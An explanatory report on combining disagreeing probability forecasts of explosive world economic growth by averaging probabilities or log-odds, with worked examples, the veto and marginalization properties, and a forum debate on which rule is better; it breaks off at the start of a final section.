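# Linear and logarithmic pooling of growth forecasts when one model nearly rules out explosive growth

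## Two growth forecasts that disagree and two ways to average them

Pooling combines several probability forecasts of the same event into one. Forecasters use it when experts or models disagree and someone needs a single number to act on. They mostly average either the probabilities or the logarithms of the odds. The two methods give similar answers for ordinary disagreements but very different ones when one of the forecasts is close to zero, as happens with long-run economic growth. Some growth models imply that growth of 30 percent or more a year is likely before 2100, while others imply that it has almost no chance of happening.

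### Gross world product and the 30 percent threshold

Gross world product (GWP) is the total value of what the world economy produces in a year. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, put it at about $74 trillion for 2019 in 1990 dollars, twice the figure for 2000. GWP has grown a little over 3 percent a year in recent decades.

In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Davidson (2021) defines explosive growth as growth in gross world product (GWP) above 30 percent a year, about ten times today's rate. The world economy doubles in roughly 23 years at 3 percent annual growth and in less than three years at 30 percent.

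The threshold comes from research on artificial intelligence. Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Davidson's, had defined "transformative AI" as AI that drives GWP growth to around 20 to 30 percent a year, and Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether ordinary economic forecasting ruled out such growth. Growth theory does not single out 30 percent, so the exact line is a convention, but it is useful because it is far above anything on record. China, in one of the fastest long expansions of any large economy, averaged 9.5 percent a year between 1979 and 2018, and much of that came from adopting technology that richer countries already had.

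### The standard story and the explosive growth story

Davidson compares two extrapolations. The first, which he calls the standard story, starts from income per head at the frontier, meaning the countries with the most advanced technology. Economists usually use the United States to represent them. Frontier income per head has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1900, with no sign of speeding up. If that trend continues, and population growth and catch-up by poorer countries add a little, GWP growth will stay near its present rate until 2100. Davidson also includes in the standard story the views that growth will slow markedly or rise slowly to about 4 percent.

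There are fairly good reasons to expect the slower version. Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), the technical paper behind his essay, describes convergence to 2.5 percent a year or less as a reasonable conventional outlook. Even the United Nations' high projection has population growth falling from about 1 percent a year to 0.7 percent by 2100, and rapid growth in poorer countries tends to fade once they have caught up, as it did in Japan. Semi-endogenous growth models also point to slower growth. In these models, each additional 1 percent improvement in technology takes more research than the one before, so steady growth needs an ever larger number of researchers, which a population that levels off cannot supply for long. This report uses the term "saturating models" for models in which growth stays near its recent rate or slows.

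The explosive growth forecast rests on a much longer record. World growth first passed 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. The first of those tenfold increases took more than six thousand years and the second about five hundred. Naively extrapolating this pattern gives 30 percent growth within a few decades. Growth is super-exponential when its rate rises over time, unlike exponential growth, which has a fixed rate and doubling time.

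The early figures are rough. For 10,000 BCE, Roodman's series multiplies 4 million people by $400 a year, an estimate of subsistence income, to get $1.6 billion. Davidson thinks the data are so poor that growth may have been flat from 5000 BCE to about 1600 and then risen in a single slow step. That would weaken the case for a smooth acceleration, but another step up would still be possible.

### Roodman's model

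An explosive model is a growth model that gives a substantial or high probability to explosive growth by 2100. Of these, Davidson examines Roodman's model most closely. In it, people invest part of each year's output in more machines and buildings, more children who survive to work, and more new ideas. These raise the next year's output, which leaves more to invest.

A loop of this kind speeds up growth only because any number of people can use the same idea at once, a property of ideas that the economist Paul Romer stressed in 1990. If the factories and workers double and the designs stay the same, output doubles. If the designs also improve, output more than doubles. An economy therefore tends to grow faster as it gets larger.

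Roodman condenses all this into a single equation for GWP. Apart from a depreciation term and a random term, the growth rate is proportional to GWP raised to a power B. If B were zero, the growth rate would be constant. Roodman's preferred estimate, from data reaching back to 10,000 BCE, is 0.55 with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of GWP raises the growth rate by roughly 46 percent. Random shocks at every instant represent plagues, wars and lucky inventions, so the model produces a range of possible histories. In one simulated history the economy takes off by 3000 BCE, and in others it still has not taken off by 5000 CE.

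Almost every path the model generates from 2019 reaches infinite output, with a median year of 2047. Infinite output is impossible, and neither Roodman nor Davidson takes the result literally. Roodman reads it as a sign of the direction the economy is heading, or of instability, since the same dynamics could also end in collapse. Davidson argues that a model can hold within limits and fail beyond them, and that growth could pass 30 percent long before physical limits bind. On his reading of the model, the median first year of explosive growth is 2043, with an 80 percent range from 2034 to 2065. That leaves a 10 percent chance of a date after 2065, so the model's probability of explosive growth by 2100 is above 90 percent.

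World growth since about 1960 has been slower than the model implies. The model's median estimate for growth in 2020 is 7 percent, more than double the actual rate of recent years. Roodman also fitted the model using only the data from before 1990, 2000, 2010 and 2019 in turn. Each time, actual GWP fell between the 20th and 30th percentiles of the model's predictions, which Davidson regards as a moderate conflict. The model fits income per head at the frontier worse, because that has grown at a nearly constant rate for over a century.

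Davidson's explanation for the misfit is that, from about 1880, people in richer countries began to have fewer children as incomes rose, so extra output no longer produced extra people and the loop broke. On this account, the model's dates deserve trust only if something restores the loop. He suggests AI capable of replacing human workers could do this, because output could then buy more labour directly.

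He also built a variant that ignores such explanations and only corrects the starting point. It divides history into periods in which GWP grows by a fixed factor, records how much the growth rate changed from each period to the next, and draws future changes at random from that record, starting from today's rate. The median date for explosive growth moves to 2082, about 40 years later than Roodman's, and the 80 percent range widens to 2035–2870. Giving old data less weight moves the median to 2093, so even with both corrections, explosive growth by 2100 is slightly more likely than not in this variant.

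A saturating model gives the same event almost no chance, and economists surveyed about growth to 2100 gave similar forecasts.

### Odds, weights and the two pools

Someone who takes both kinds of model seriously needs a way to combine their probabilities. Neyman's doctoral thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), illustrates the general problem with a meteorologist who must give a governor a single probability that a hurricane will hit Miami. The meteorologist trusts three weather models equally, and they give 10, 25 and 70 percent.

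The odds of an event are the probability p that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, or p / (1 − p). A probability of 50 percent corresponds to odds of 1, and a probability of 30 percent to odds of 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are zero at 50 percent, positive above it and negative below it.

| Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
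|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.33 | 0.85 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.43 | −0.85 |
| 10% | 0.11 | −2.20 |
| 1% | 0.0101 | −4.60 |
| 0.1% | 0.0010 | −6.91 |

Both rules also need weights, which express how much the person doing the combining relies on each forecast. Weights are positive numbers that add up to one. With two forecasts p₁ and p₂ and weights w₁ and w₂, the linear pool is the weighted arithmetic mean of the probabilities:

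P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂

The logarithmic pool takes a weighted geometric mean instead. For a yes-or-no event, one multiplies the two probabilities of "yes", each raised to the power of its weight, does the same for the two probabilities of "no", and rescales the two results so that they add up to one. Rescaling leaves the ratio between them unchanged, and that ratio is the weighted geometric mean of the odds. Taking logarithms turns it into an ordinary average of log-odds:

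ln [P / (1 − P)] = w₁ ln [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] + w₂ ln [p₂ / (1 − p₂)]

Suppose one growth model gives a 30 percent probability of explosive growth by 2100, another gives 50 percent, and the two have equal weights. The linear pool is 40 percent. The logarithmic pool averages the log odds, −0.85 and 0, to get about −0.42, which corresponds to odds of 0.65 and a probability of 39.6 percent. The difference is too small to affect a decision. With a weight of three quarters on the 30 percent forecast and one quarter on the other, the linear pool is 35 percent and the logarithmic pool is 34.6 percent.

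The hurricane forecasts are further apart, and so are the pools, at 35 percent for the linear and about 31 percent for the logarithmic. The table shows why. In the middle of the range, equal steps in probability are close to equal steps in log-odds, so averaging either one gives similar results. Near zero, the same step in probability is a much larger step in log-odds. Going from 10 percent to 1 percent is a drop of nine percentage points and 2.4 units of log-odds, while going from 1 percent to 0.1 percent is a drop of less than one percentage point but another 2.3 units.

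Roodman's model gives explosive growth by 2100 a probability above 90 percent, Davidson's variant gives it a little above one half, and a saturating model may give it one in a thousand, one in a billion, or less. What should the combined probability be when one input is that close to zero?

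## How a near-zero forecast changes each average

Suppose an explosive model assigns an 80 percent probability to explosive growth by 2100 and a saturating model assigns a smaller probability, q. With equal weights, the linear pool is 40 percent plus half of q. A probability of 80 percent corresponds to odds of 4, so the equally weighted logarithmic pool has odds of √(4q / (1 − q)).

If q is 10 percent, the saturating model's odds are 1/9. Multiplying by 4 gives 4/9, and taking the square root gives odds of 2/3, or a probability of 40 percent. The linear pool is 45 percent, so the choice of rule makes little difference when q is this large. The table repeats the calculation for smaller values of q, and for a forecaster who gives the saturating model a weight of only 10 percent.

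| Saturating model's probability (q) | Linear pool, equal weights | Logarithmic pool, equal weights | Linear pool, 10% weight on saturating model | Logarithmic pool, 10% weight on saturating model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 40% | 73% | 73.7% |
| 1% | 40.5% | 16.7% | 72.1% | 68.7% |
| 0.1% | 40.05% | 6.0% | 72.01% | 63.6% |
| One in a million | 40% | 0.2% | 72% | 46.7% |
| 10⁻¹⁴² | 40% | 2 × 10⁻⁷¹ | 72% | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

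With equal weights, the two rules already give very different results when q is 1 percent. As q falls further toward zero, the linear pool barely changes, while the logarithmic pool keeps falling toward zero too.

This matters because a saturating model usually gives a near-zero forecast, meaning a probability so small that its exact size is hard to defend. Few people could explain why the chance of 30 percent growth should be one in a million rather than one in a billion, yet moving from the first to the second cuts the logarithmic pool from 0.2 percent to 0.006 percent, a factor of about 32. The linear pool is 40 percent in both cases.

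### The linear pool's floor and the logarithmic pool's veto

Both patterns follow from the formulas. Let w be the weight on the explosive model. The linear pool is

P = 0.8w + (1 − w)q

Since q cannot be negative, P cannot fall below 0.8w. That floor is 40 percent when w is 50 percent and 72 percent when w is 90 percent. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) compares linear pooling to a random dictatorship, in which the group picks one member by lottery, with chances equal to the weights, and adopts that member's forecast. If the lottery picks the explosive model half the time, the saturating model's forecast has no effect in those cases.

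The floor is proportional to w, the weight on the explosive model, so a forecaster who sets w at 5 percent gets a floor of 4 percent. Under the linear pool, forecasters who disagree about the probability of explosive growth therefore disagree mostly about w. It matters little whether the saturating model's probability is 0.1 percent or zero.

The logarithmic pool is easier to follow in odds:

P / (1 − P) = 4ʷ × [q / (1 − q)]¹⁻ʷ

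When q is tiny, q / (1 − q) is almost equal to q, so the pooled odds are close to 4ʷ × q¹⁻ʷ, where 1 − w is the saturating model's weight. The explosive model contributes only the factor 4ʷ, which is at most 4, so it can't keep the pooled odds from approaching zero as q does.

*No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2022) uses the same scaling in a more general example. One expert gives an outcome a probability of e⁻ᵀ, where T is any large number, and another gives it one half. If the first expert has weight w, the logarithmic pool gives the outcome a probability of roughly e⁻ʷᵀ. With equal weights, forecasts of 0.1 percent and 50 percent pool to about 3 percent under the logarithmic rule and about 25 percent under the linear one.

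If one forecast with any positive weight falls to exactly zero, the logarithmic pool is also zero, whatever the other forecasts are. Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues (2022), in *Fusion of Probability Density Functions*, call this the "veto property" and warn that it can cause problems. The linear pool gives an event zero probability only when every forecast with positive weight does.

The difference also matters outside economics. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2022), in *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis using Bayesian Inference*, asked eight experts how steel moved through the United States economy in 2012 and combined their answers into one starting distribution. They point out that a logarithmic pool excludes any value that even one expert considers impossible, while a linear pool keeps every value that some expert considers plausible.

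Koliander and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in systems that use several sensors to track an unknown number of moving objects. Logarithmic pooling is more sensitive to missed detections, because one sensor that fails to register a real object can remove it from the combined estimate. Linear pooling is more sensitive to clutter, meaning false alarms from a single sensor. Growth forecasts have both problems. If explosive growth is possible but the saturating model has no mechanism for it, that model's near-zero forecast is a missed detection. If the explosive model extrapolates a pattern that has ended, its 80 percent forecast is a false alarm, and the linear pool keeps much of it.

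### How much weight a veto needs

Giving the saturating model little weight limits its veto when its forecast, q, is moderately small. With equal weights, every tenfold cut in q divides the pooled odds by about 3.2. With a weight of 10 percent on the saturating model, the same cut divides them by only about 1.26, so reducing the pooled odds by a factor of ten takes ten tenfold cuts. A saturating forecast of one in a million still leaves a pooled probability of 46.7 percent, as the table shows. To bring the pooled probability down to 1 percent, q would have to be around 10⁻²⁵.

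Ordinary formulas produce probabilities much smaller than that. A normal curve centred on 2.1 percent growth with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points gives growth above 30 percent a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴². With q near 10⁻¹⁴², a weight of 10 percent is enough for a veto. Raising 10⁻¹⁴² to the power 0.1 gives 10⁻¹⁴·², or about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵, and the explosive model's factor is 4⁰·⁹, or about 3.5. Multiplying these gives a pooled probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, even though the explosive model has nine tenths of the weight and gives a probability of 80 percent.

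Even a weight of 1 percent on the saturating model lowers the logarithmic pool from 80 percent to about 13 percent, and a weight of 1.8 percent lowers it to about 1 percent. Only a forecast of exactly zero forces the pool to zero at every positive weight, but a forecast of 10⁻¹⁴² has the same practical effect at any weight a forecaster is likely to choose.

### Equally extreme forecasts cancel out

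The logarithmic pool treats high and low probabilities alike. If one model gives 99.99 percent and another 0.01 percent, their odds are 9,999 and 1/9,999, which multiply to 1. With equal weights, the logarithmic pool is therefore 50 percent, the same as the linear pool. The 0.01 percent forecast doesn't pull the logarithmic pool below the linear pool here because the opposing forecast is just as extreme.

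One forecast can therefore veto the other only if it is more extreme. In log-odds, 80 percent is 1.4 and one in a million is −13.8, so the average is −6.2, or 0.2 percent. To balance a forecast of one in a million, the explosive model would have to assign 99.9999 percent. Raising its forecast from 80 to 99 percent, which is about as confident as a forecaster could reasonably be about growth decades from now, lifts the logarithmic pool only from 0.2 to 1.0 percent, while the linear pool goes from 40 to 49.5 percent.

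If an overconfident explosive model gave explosive growth a probability of exactly one, the logarithmic pool would too, even if a cautious saturating model gave it only a small probability. This is because the explosive model would give the alternative a probability of zero. If the saturating model gave explosive growth exactly zero, the logarithmic pool would not exist, because the formula would multiply every outcome's probability by zero and leave nothing to rescale. Koliander and colleagues therefore restrict the rule to forecasts that give every outcome some probability.

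In the growth case, though, a saturating model with a narrow bell curve leaves practically no chance of explosive growth by 2100, while Roodman's model still leaves some chance that it won't happen.

### Pooling whole growth distributions

Growth models often give a full probability distribution over growth rates, not just a yes-or-no forecast. A forecaster can pool these distributions first and then calculate the probability of growth above 30 percent. This is a tail probability, the probability of an outcome beyond an extreme threshold.

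This example uses two normal curves for world growth late this century. The saturating curve has a mean of 2.1 percent and a standard deviation of 1.1 points, both from a survey of economists. The explosive curve has a mean of 40 percent and a standard deviation of 12 points, chosen for illustration so that about 80 percent of it lies above 30 percent. Thirty percent growth is 0.8 standard deviations below the explosive mean and 25.4 above the saturating mean. The tail of a normal curve shrinks slightly faster than exp(−z²/2), where z is the distance from the mean in standard deviations, so the probability of growth above 30 percent under the saturating curve is 3 × 10⁻¹⁴².

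The linear pool adds half of one curve to half of the other, which produces two humps, one near 2 percent growth and one near 40. Its mean is 21 percent, halfway between the two means, and its spread is about 21 points, mostly because the humps are so far apart. The mean is a poor summary because neither model forecasts growth of 21 percent. The pool gives only about a 2 percent chance of growth between 10 and 20 percent. It gives about a 40 percent chance of growth above 30 percent, which is half of the explosive curve's 79.8 percent plus a negligible amount from the saturating curve.

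The logarithmic pool of two normal curves is another normal curve, with a single hump. Its mean m and spread s come from the formulas

1/s² = w₁/s₁² + w₂/s₂²

m = s² × (w₁m₁/s₁² + w₂m₂/s₂²)

A curve's precision is 1/s², so narrower curves are more precise. The pooled precision is the weighted average of the two precisions, and the pooled mean is the average of the two means, each weighted by its model's weight times its precision. The saturating curve is about 119 times as precise as the explosive one (144 / 1.21). With equal weights, its mean therefore has 99.2 percent of the influence, and the pooled curve has a mean of 2.4 percent and a spread of 1.5. Thirty percent growth is 17.8 spreads above that mean, and the probability of growth at least that high is about 3 × 10⁻⁷¹.

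In the logarithmic pool, the explosive model has half the weight but moves the central forecast by only about a third of a percentage point, and it has practically no effect on the chance of explosive growth. This is because a logarithmic pool concentrates on outcomes to which both models give a reasonable probability. Growth of 2 percent is 3.2 spreads below the explosive model's mean, which makes it unlikely under that model but far from impossible. Growth of 40 percent is 34 spreads above the saturating model's mean, so that model practically rules it out.

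The logarithmic pool therefore depends heavily on the width of the saturating curve. If the curve's spread were 5 points instead of 1.1, the logarithmic pool would give explosive growth a probability of about 0.03 percent, some 67 orders of magnitude higher. The linear pool would stay at 40 percent.

### How the choice of categories affects the logarithmic pool

A forecaster can also calculate the combined chance of explosive growth by first reading off each curve's tail probability, 79.8 percent and 3 × 10⁻¹⁴², and then applying the yes-or-no formula. The linear pool is unchanged. The logarithmic pool is about 3.5 × 10⁻⁷¹, compared with 3.2 × 10⁻⁷¹ from pooling the whole curves. The difference is too small to affect any decision, but it is not a rounding error. It arises because the logarithmic pool depends on how the forecaster groups the outcomes before pooling.

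The effect is easier to see with fewer categories. Suppose two models, each with a weight of one half, assign the probabilities in the table to low, middle and explosive growth.

| | Low | Middle | Explosive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive model | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Saturating model | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| Linear pool | 55% | 19.95% | 25.05% |
| Logarithmic pool | 68.5% | 27.8% | 3.6% |

Suppose the forecaster only cares whether growth is explosive, and merges the low and middle categories into "ordinary growth" before pooling. The explosive model then assigns 50 percent each to ordinary and explosive growth, and the saturating model assigns 99.9 percent to ordinary growth and 0.1 percent to explosive growth. Merging lowers the logarithmic pool's probability of explosive growth from 3.6 to 3.1 percent, although neither model's forecast has changed. The linear pool's probability is 25.05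 percent before and after merging.

Merging the low and middle categories lowers the logarithmic pool's probability of explosive growth because the geometric mean of two sums is at least as large as the sum of the geometric means. Before rescaling, the low and middle categories have geometric means of 0.424 and 0.172, which add up to 0.597. Merged into one category, they have a geometric mean of 0.707. The figure for explosive growth is 0.022 in both cases, so it is a smaller share of the total after the merger. The merged and separate figures for ordinary growth would be equal only if the models agreed on how to split it between low and middle, and here they disagree strongly.

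Splitting the explosive category has the opposite effect. Suppose the explosive model divides its 50 percent into 10 percent for growth of 30 to 50 percent a year and 40 percent for anything faster, and the saturating model puts 99.9 percent of its 0.1 percent in the slower group. The logarithmic pool's total for explosive growth drops from 3.6 to about 1.8 percent, even though the two models' forecasts for explosive growth as a whole are still 50 and 0.1 percent.

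The result of logarithmic pooling can depend on how the outcomes are grouped. Neyman describes a monster that is under one of three beds. One expert looks under the first bed, sees nothing, and gives the beds 0.04, 49.98 and 49.98 percent. Another looks under the second bed, also sees nothing, and gives 49.98, 0.04 and 49.98 percent. The logarithmic pool puts 94.6 percent on the third bed. But if the experts are asked only whether the monster is under the third bed, both answer 49.98 percent, and so the pool is 49.98 percent too. The third bed became likely because each expert had nearly ruled out a different bed, and the yes-or-no question leaves that information out.

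Pettigrew and Weisberg's *Geometric Pooling* therefore defines the logarithmic pool (which it calls the geometric pool) only over a specified partition, a list of outcomes that covers every possibility without overlaps. Anyone who reports a logarithmic pool of growth forecasts has chosen such a list and should state it, because "explosive or not", "low, middle or explosive" and a continuous range of growth rates can all give different answers.

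The linear pool avoids the problem because it has the marginalization property. *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (2013) defines this as getting the same probability for an event whether one pools the forecasts before or after adding up the outcomes that make up the event. In the example above, the linear pool gives low growth 55 percent and middle growth 19.95 percent, for a total of 74.95 percent. Merging the two outcomes in each forecast first gives 50 and 99.9 percent, which also average 74.95 percent.

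Koliander and colleagues prove that a pooling rule with the marginalization property must be a linear pool if it also returns the shared forecast whenever all the inputs agree. A forecaster who accepts this mild condition about agreement and wants the answer not to depend on the categories must therefore average probabilities.

Some authors doubt that the property is a virtue. In an example from *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013), a man wants to know whether Richard Nixon's legal residence is New Jersey or California, so he telephones two professors he does not know. He suspects that many professors are eccentric, so he also asks each of them for the probability that Nixon is an extraterrestrial, and plans to ignore anyone who gives a positive one. One professor does, so he should give the other all the weight. A linear pool with fixed weights would waste this information, because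 it would return the same probabilities for New Jersey and California whether or not he had asked the extra question.

The example carries over to growth models. Someone who looks only at a model's probability of growth above 30 percent doesn't see its forecasts for 6 or 8 percent, which might show how far to trust its near-zero forecast. Adjusting the weights after seeing the full forecast is sensible, but the weights then depend on the forecasts, and as Koliander and colleagues point out, the resulting rule is no longer linear. The marginalization property holds only if the forecaster sets the weights without regard to the forecasts.

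### What each rule minimises

The floor and the veto both arise from how each rule picks the pooled forecast. Each picks the one closest, on average, to the individual forecasts, but the two rules measure closeness in opposite directions.

The measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It shows how badly one forecast, B, accounts for outcomes that occur with the frequencies in another forecast, A. For each outcome, one takes the logarithm of A's probability divided by B's, and then averages these logarithms using A's probabilities:

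D(A, B) = Σ A(x) ln [A(x) / B(x)]

The divergence D(A, B) is zero when the forecasts are identical and positive otherwise. It becomes very large when an outcome is fairly likely under A but has almost no probability under B. The reverse case adds little to the divergence, because an outcome that is very unlikely under A hardly counts in the average. D(A, B) and D(B, A) therefore generally differ.

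According to Koliander and colleagues, the linear pool is the forecast P that minimises the weighted average of D(model, P), and the logarithmic pool is the one that minimises the weighted average of D(P, model). D(model, P) averages over outcomes drawn from the model, so it is large when the pool gives some of those outcomes much less probability than the model does. D(P, model) averages over outcomes drawn from the pool, so it is large when the pool gives significant probability to outcomes that have almost none under the model.

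The two pooled forecasts in the first table show how large these penalties are in the 80 percent example, where the saturating model gives a probability of one in a million and the two models have equal weights.

| Pooled probability of explosive growth | Average of D(model, P) | Average of D(P, model) |
|---|---|---|
| 40% (linear pool) | 0.42 | 2.62 |
| 0.2% (logarithmic pool) | 2.24 | 0.80 |

In the middle column, a pooled forecast of 0.2 percent for explosive growth does badly because the explosive model assigns it a probability of 80 percent. The divergence from that model alone is 4.47. The saturating model adds almost nothing because its forecast is nearly identical to the pooled one.

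In the right-hand column, a pooled forecast of 40 percent does badly because the saturating model gives explosive growth one chance in a million, which makes the divergence from that model 4.85. Lowering the pooled forecast to 0.2 percent removes nearly all of this divergence. It raises the divergence from the explosive model only to 1.59, because that model still gives ordinary growth a 20 percent chance. Even a forecast of zero would raise it only to ln 5, or about 1.61. The logarithmic pool is near zero because a low forecast reduces the divergence from the saturating model by far more than it increases the divergence from the explosive one.

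These penalties can become infinite when a forecast is exactly zero. If the saturating model gives zero, D(P, model) is infinite for any pooled forecast above zero, so the logarithmic pool must be zero. The linear pool must be above zero if the explosive model gives 80 percent, because D(model, P) is then infinite for a pooled forecast of zero.

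## The case for averaging probabilities

The logarithmic pool gives explosive growth a 0.2 percent chance when it weights an 80 percent forecast and a one-in-a-million forecast equally. Defenders of the linear pool think the chance should be 40 percent, which is 200 times higher, and their main argument relies on the law of total probability.

### When exactly one model is right

Suppose a forecaster is sure that either the explosive model or the saturating model is right, but cannot tell which. The law of total probability covers this situation. It multiplies the chance of each case by the chance of the event in that case, and adds up the products:

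P(explosive growth) = P(explosive model is right) × 0.8 + P(saturating model is right) × q

The linear pool weights each model's probability by the chance that the model is right. If two models each have a one-half chance of being right, and one gives explosive growth a probability of 80 percent while the other gives it one in a million, the pooled probability is 40.00005 percent.

A fair coin can represent the forecaster's uncertainty about which model is right. Each round, an operator flips the coin. On heads, he runs a machine that pays out 80 percent of the time, and on tails, he runs one that pays out once in a million plays. In 1,000 rounds, the first machine runs about 500 times and pays out about 400 times, and the second almost certainly never pays out. Someone who averaged the log-odds would expect two payouts. He would gladly sell, for one cent, a ticket worth a dollar if the machine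 pays out that round, and he would lose an average of about 39 cents a round.

Scoring the forecasts for accuracy leads to the same answer. The log score is minus the logarithm of the probability a forecast gave to what happened, so lower is better. If the two models are equally likely to be right, a forecast of 40 percent has an expected score of 0.67, the lowest possible, compared with 2.49 for a forecast of 0.2 percent.

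The argument also works over time. If research next year settled which model was right, the forecast would move to 80 percent or to almost zero. Someone who thinks the two outcomes equally likely and reports 0.2 percent today expects their forecast to rise to 40 percent on average, so they should already have raised it. A forecast of 0.2 percent makes sense only if the explosive model has about one chance in 400 of being right, which contradicts the equal weights.

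### Two surveyors and a house

An example from an online debate shows how logarithmic pooling can go wrong. Two surveyors estimate the chance that a traveller's rented house will collapse tonight. One says 50 percent and the other says one in ten trillion. With equal weights, the linear pool is 25 percent and the logarithmic pool is about one in three million, which is low enough that most people would treat the house as safe.

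Suppose a hotel would cost the traveller $200 and he values avoiding death at $10 million. He should leave the house if the chance of collapse is above one in 50,000. The linear pool is 12,500 times that threshold, so he should leave. The logarithmic pool is about 60 times below it, so if he relied on that pool he would stay, even though one of his two surveyors puts the chance of collapse at 50%.

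A critic in the same debate replied that both surveyors must be joking, drunk or badly calibrated. Rented houses do not have an even chance of collapsing on a given night, and a house with a nightly risk of one in ten trillion would have less than a 1 percent chance of collapsing in the next hundred million years. On this view, the traveller should ignore both surveyors and use the rate at which rented houses collapse, which is closer to the logarithmic pool than to the linear one.

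This is a good reason to doubt the 25 percent, but it does not make the traveller safe. If he gives the alarming surveyor only a 1 percent chance of being right, the linear pool is still 0.5 percent, or 250 times his threshold. Staying is sensible only if that chance is below one in 25,000. He could hardly have so little confidence in a professional who has inspected the house, though he might in a stranger.

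The debate also produced a version about gains. One option pays 10 for certain, and the other pays 500,000 with a probability that one expert puts at 10 percent and another at one in a billion. The gamble is worth 25,000 under the linear pool but only about 5 under the logarithmic pool, which is less than the certain 10. If the second expert said exactly zero, the gamble would be worth nothing under the logarithmic pool, however large the prize. Preparing for explosive growth is a similar choice if preparation takes few resources and being caught unprepared would do great harm.

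### The post "Average probabilities, not log odds"

Alex Mennen made the fullest case for the linear pool in a forum post, *Average probabilities, not log odds*. He starts with someone who would bet on an event at odds of 1 to 99, would bet against it at 1 to 9, and would refuse any bet in between. That person's probability lies between 1 and 10 percent. Averaging the log-odds gives 3.2 percent, and averaging the probabilities gives 5.5 percent, which Mennen prefers.

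He argues first that when exactly one of several outcomes will happen, their probabilities must add up to 100 percent. Three experts consider outcomes A, B and C, exactly one of which will happen. Each gives 50 percent to a different outcome and 25 percent to each of the other two. Averaging the log-odds separately for each outcome gives about 32.5 percent for each, a total of about 97 percent. Averaging the probabilities gives one third for each, a total of 100 percent.

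Jaime Sevilla, who recommends averaging log-odds by default, disputes this in *A Bayesian Aggregation Paradox*. He points out that pooling the three-way forecasts as a whole also gives one third each. He attributes the problem to merging B and C into "not A" before pooling, because the strength of an expert's evidence about "not A" depends on how likely B and C were to begin with. Mennen answers that the probability of A then depends on whether anyone also asked about B and C, and that the extra questions can only raise it. A forecaster who knows in advance that asking about B and C will raise the probability of A should raise it without asking.

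Mennen's point is logically correct but matters little for growth forecasts. In the earlier example with low, middle and explosive growth, merging two categories lowered the logarithmic pool from 3.6 to 3.1 percent, while the linear pool was 25 percent.

Mennen's second argument concerns the case where one model is right. In a later exchange, he noted that Sevilla had already accepted the linear pool for this case. Mennen's version assumes that one expert is well calibrated and has used all the available information, that the others add nothing, and that the listener has no idea which expert is the good one, even after seeing their probabilities.

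That last condition can fail, because a listener may be able to tell from the numbers who knows more. *Mixing Expert Opinion* (Weatherson, 2021) describes a game with 25 white and 25 black marbles, one of which the organiser has secretly marked. One expert inspects a jar that holds the marked marble and 19 others. The organiser then removes ten unmarked marbles and shows the jar to a second expert, who knows more because the marked marble is now one of ten. Each expert states the probability that the marked marble is white, and the first rounds to the nearest tenth. A listener hears both numbers but not who gave which.

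If the listener hears forecasts of 20 and 50 percent, the correct answer is 20.2 percent, far from both the linear pool's 35 percent and the logarithmic pool's 33 percent. The listener started at 50 percent, and it takes evidence to move an expert away from that, so the expert who has moved further is probably better informed. The rule of thumb in this game is to follow the forecast furthest from the starting point.

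A commenter on Mennen's post found a related result by simulation. The simulated experts all started at a probability of 50 percent and saw the same evidence arrive, but each stopped watching at a random time. Averaging log-odds beat averaging probabilities over a wide range of settings, because the more extreme forecasts tended to come from experts who had watched for longer. Mennen misread the set-up at first and then accepted it.

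The implications of these results for growth depend on the probability a forecaster starts with. Mennen gives an example where the extreme number reflects no special knowledge. Two experts forecast the next 20 flips of a coin. One gives every possible sequence the same probability, about one in a million, and the other gives 10 percent to one particular sequence. The second expert is making the surprising claim, although 10 percent looks like the moderate figure. Similarly, a forecaster who starts out thinking 30 percent growth is extremely unlikely should see the explosive model's 80 percent as the bold forecast, while one who starts near 50 percent should see the saturating model's one in a million as the bold forecast. Weatherson's reasoning also assumes that both experts reached their numbers by weighing evidence, which isn't true of a number like 10⁻¹⁴² that comes from the tail of a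 bell curve.

Mennen's two remaining arguments against trusting extreme numbers are more practical. First, a single unreliable source can override all the others in an average of log-odds, but can move an average of many probabilities only a little. Second, decisions depend on probabilities, so someone who cares about the gap between 1 percent and 0.01 percent should care more about the chance that the expert who said 1 percent has good reasons than about the exact size of the smaller number.

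### Bets and what they reveal

The post then returns to the person who accepts bets only at the ends of a range. Mennen's explanation is that an offer to bet is evidence, since the other side may know something. Someone might bet on an event only at prices that imply a probability below 2 percent, and against it only at prices that imply more than 50 percent. The 2 and 50 percent are the probabilities they would hold after learning that the other side had good evidence against the event and for it, respectively. If they are equally likely to learn either, their probability today is the average of the two, or 26 percent.

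The betting argument is sound. It applies the law of total probability again and establishes that a forecaster should average probabilities. But the range of acceptable bets does not show that the two discoveries are equally likely, so the argument does not establish that the weights should be equal. Every number in the range is an average for some choice of weights. For example, the logarithmic midpoint of 2 and 50 percent is 12.5 percent, which is also a weighted average with about 22 percent of the weight on the 50 percent forecast.

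Mennen describes a case where neither average works. Two experts start from 50 percent, collect independent evidence, and both arrive at 25 percent. Each has found evidence of 3 to 1 against the event, which combines to 9 to 1, so the pooled probability should be 10 percent. Had both started from 10 percent and risen to 25, it should be 50 percent. Growth models do not fit this case well because they draw on overlapping historical records, so their evidence is far from independent.

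The post calls averaging log-odds senseless. Mennen later withdrew the word because the method had performed well in practice, though he still doubted that it had a good theoretical basis.

### Does it matter how small the sceptic's number is?

The linear pool is practically the same whether the saturating model gives explosive growth a probability of one in a thousand or one in a billion. Critics say this throws away information, since the second probability is a million times smaller.

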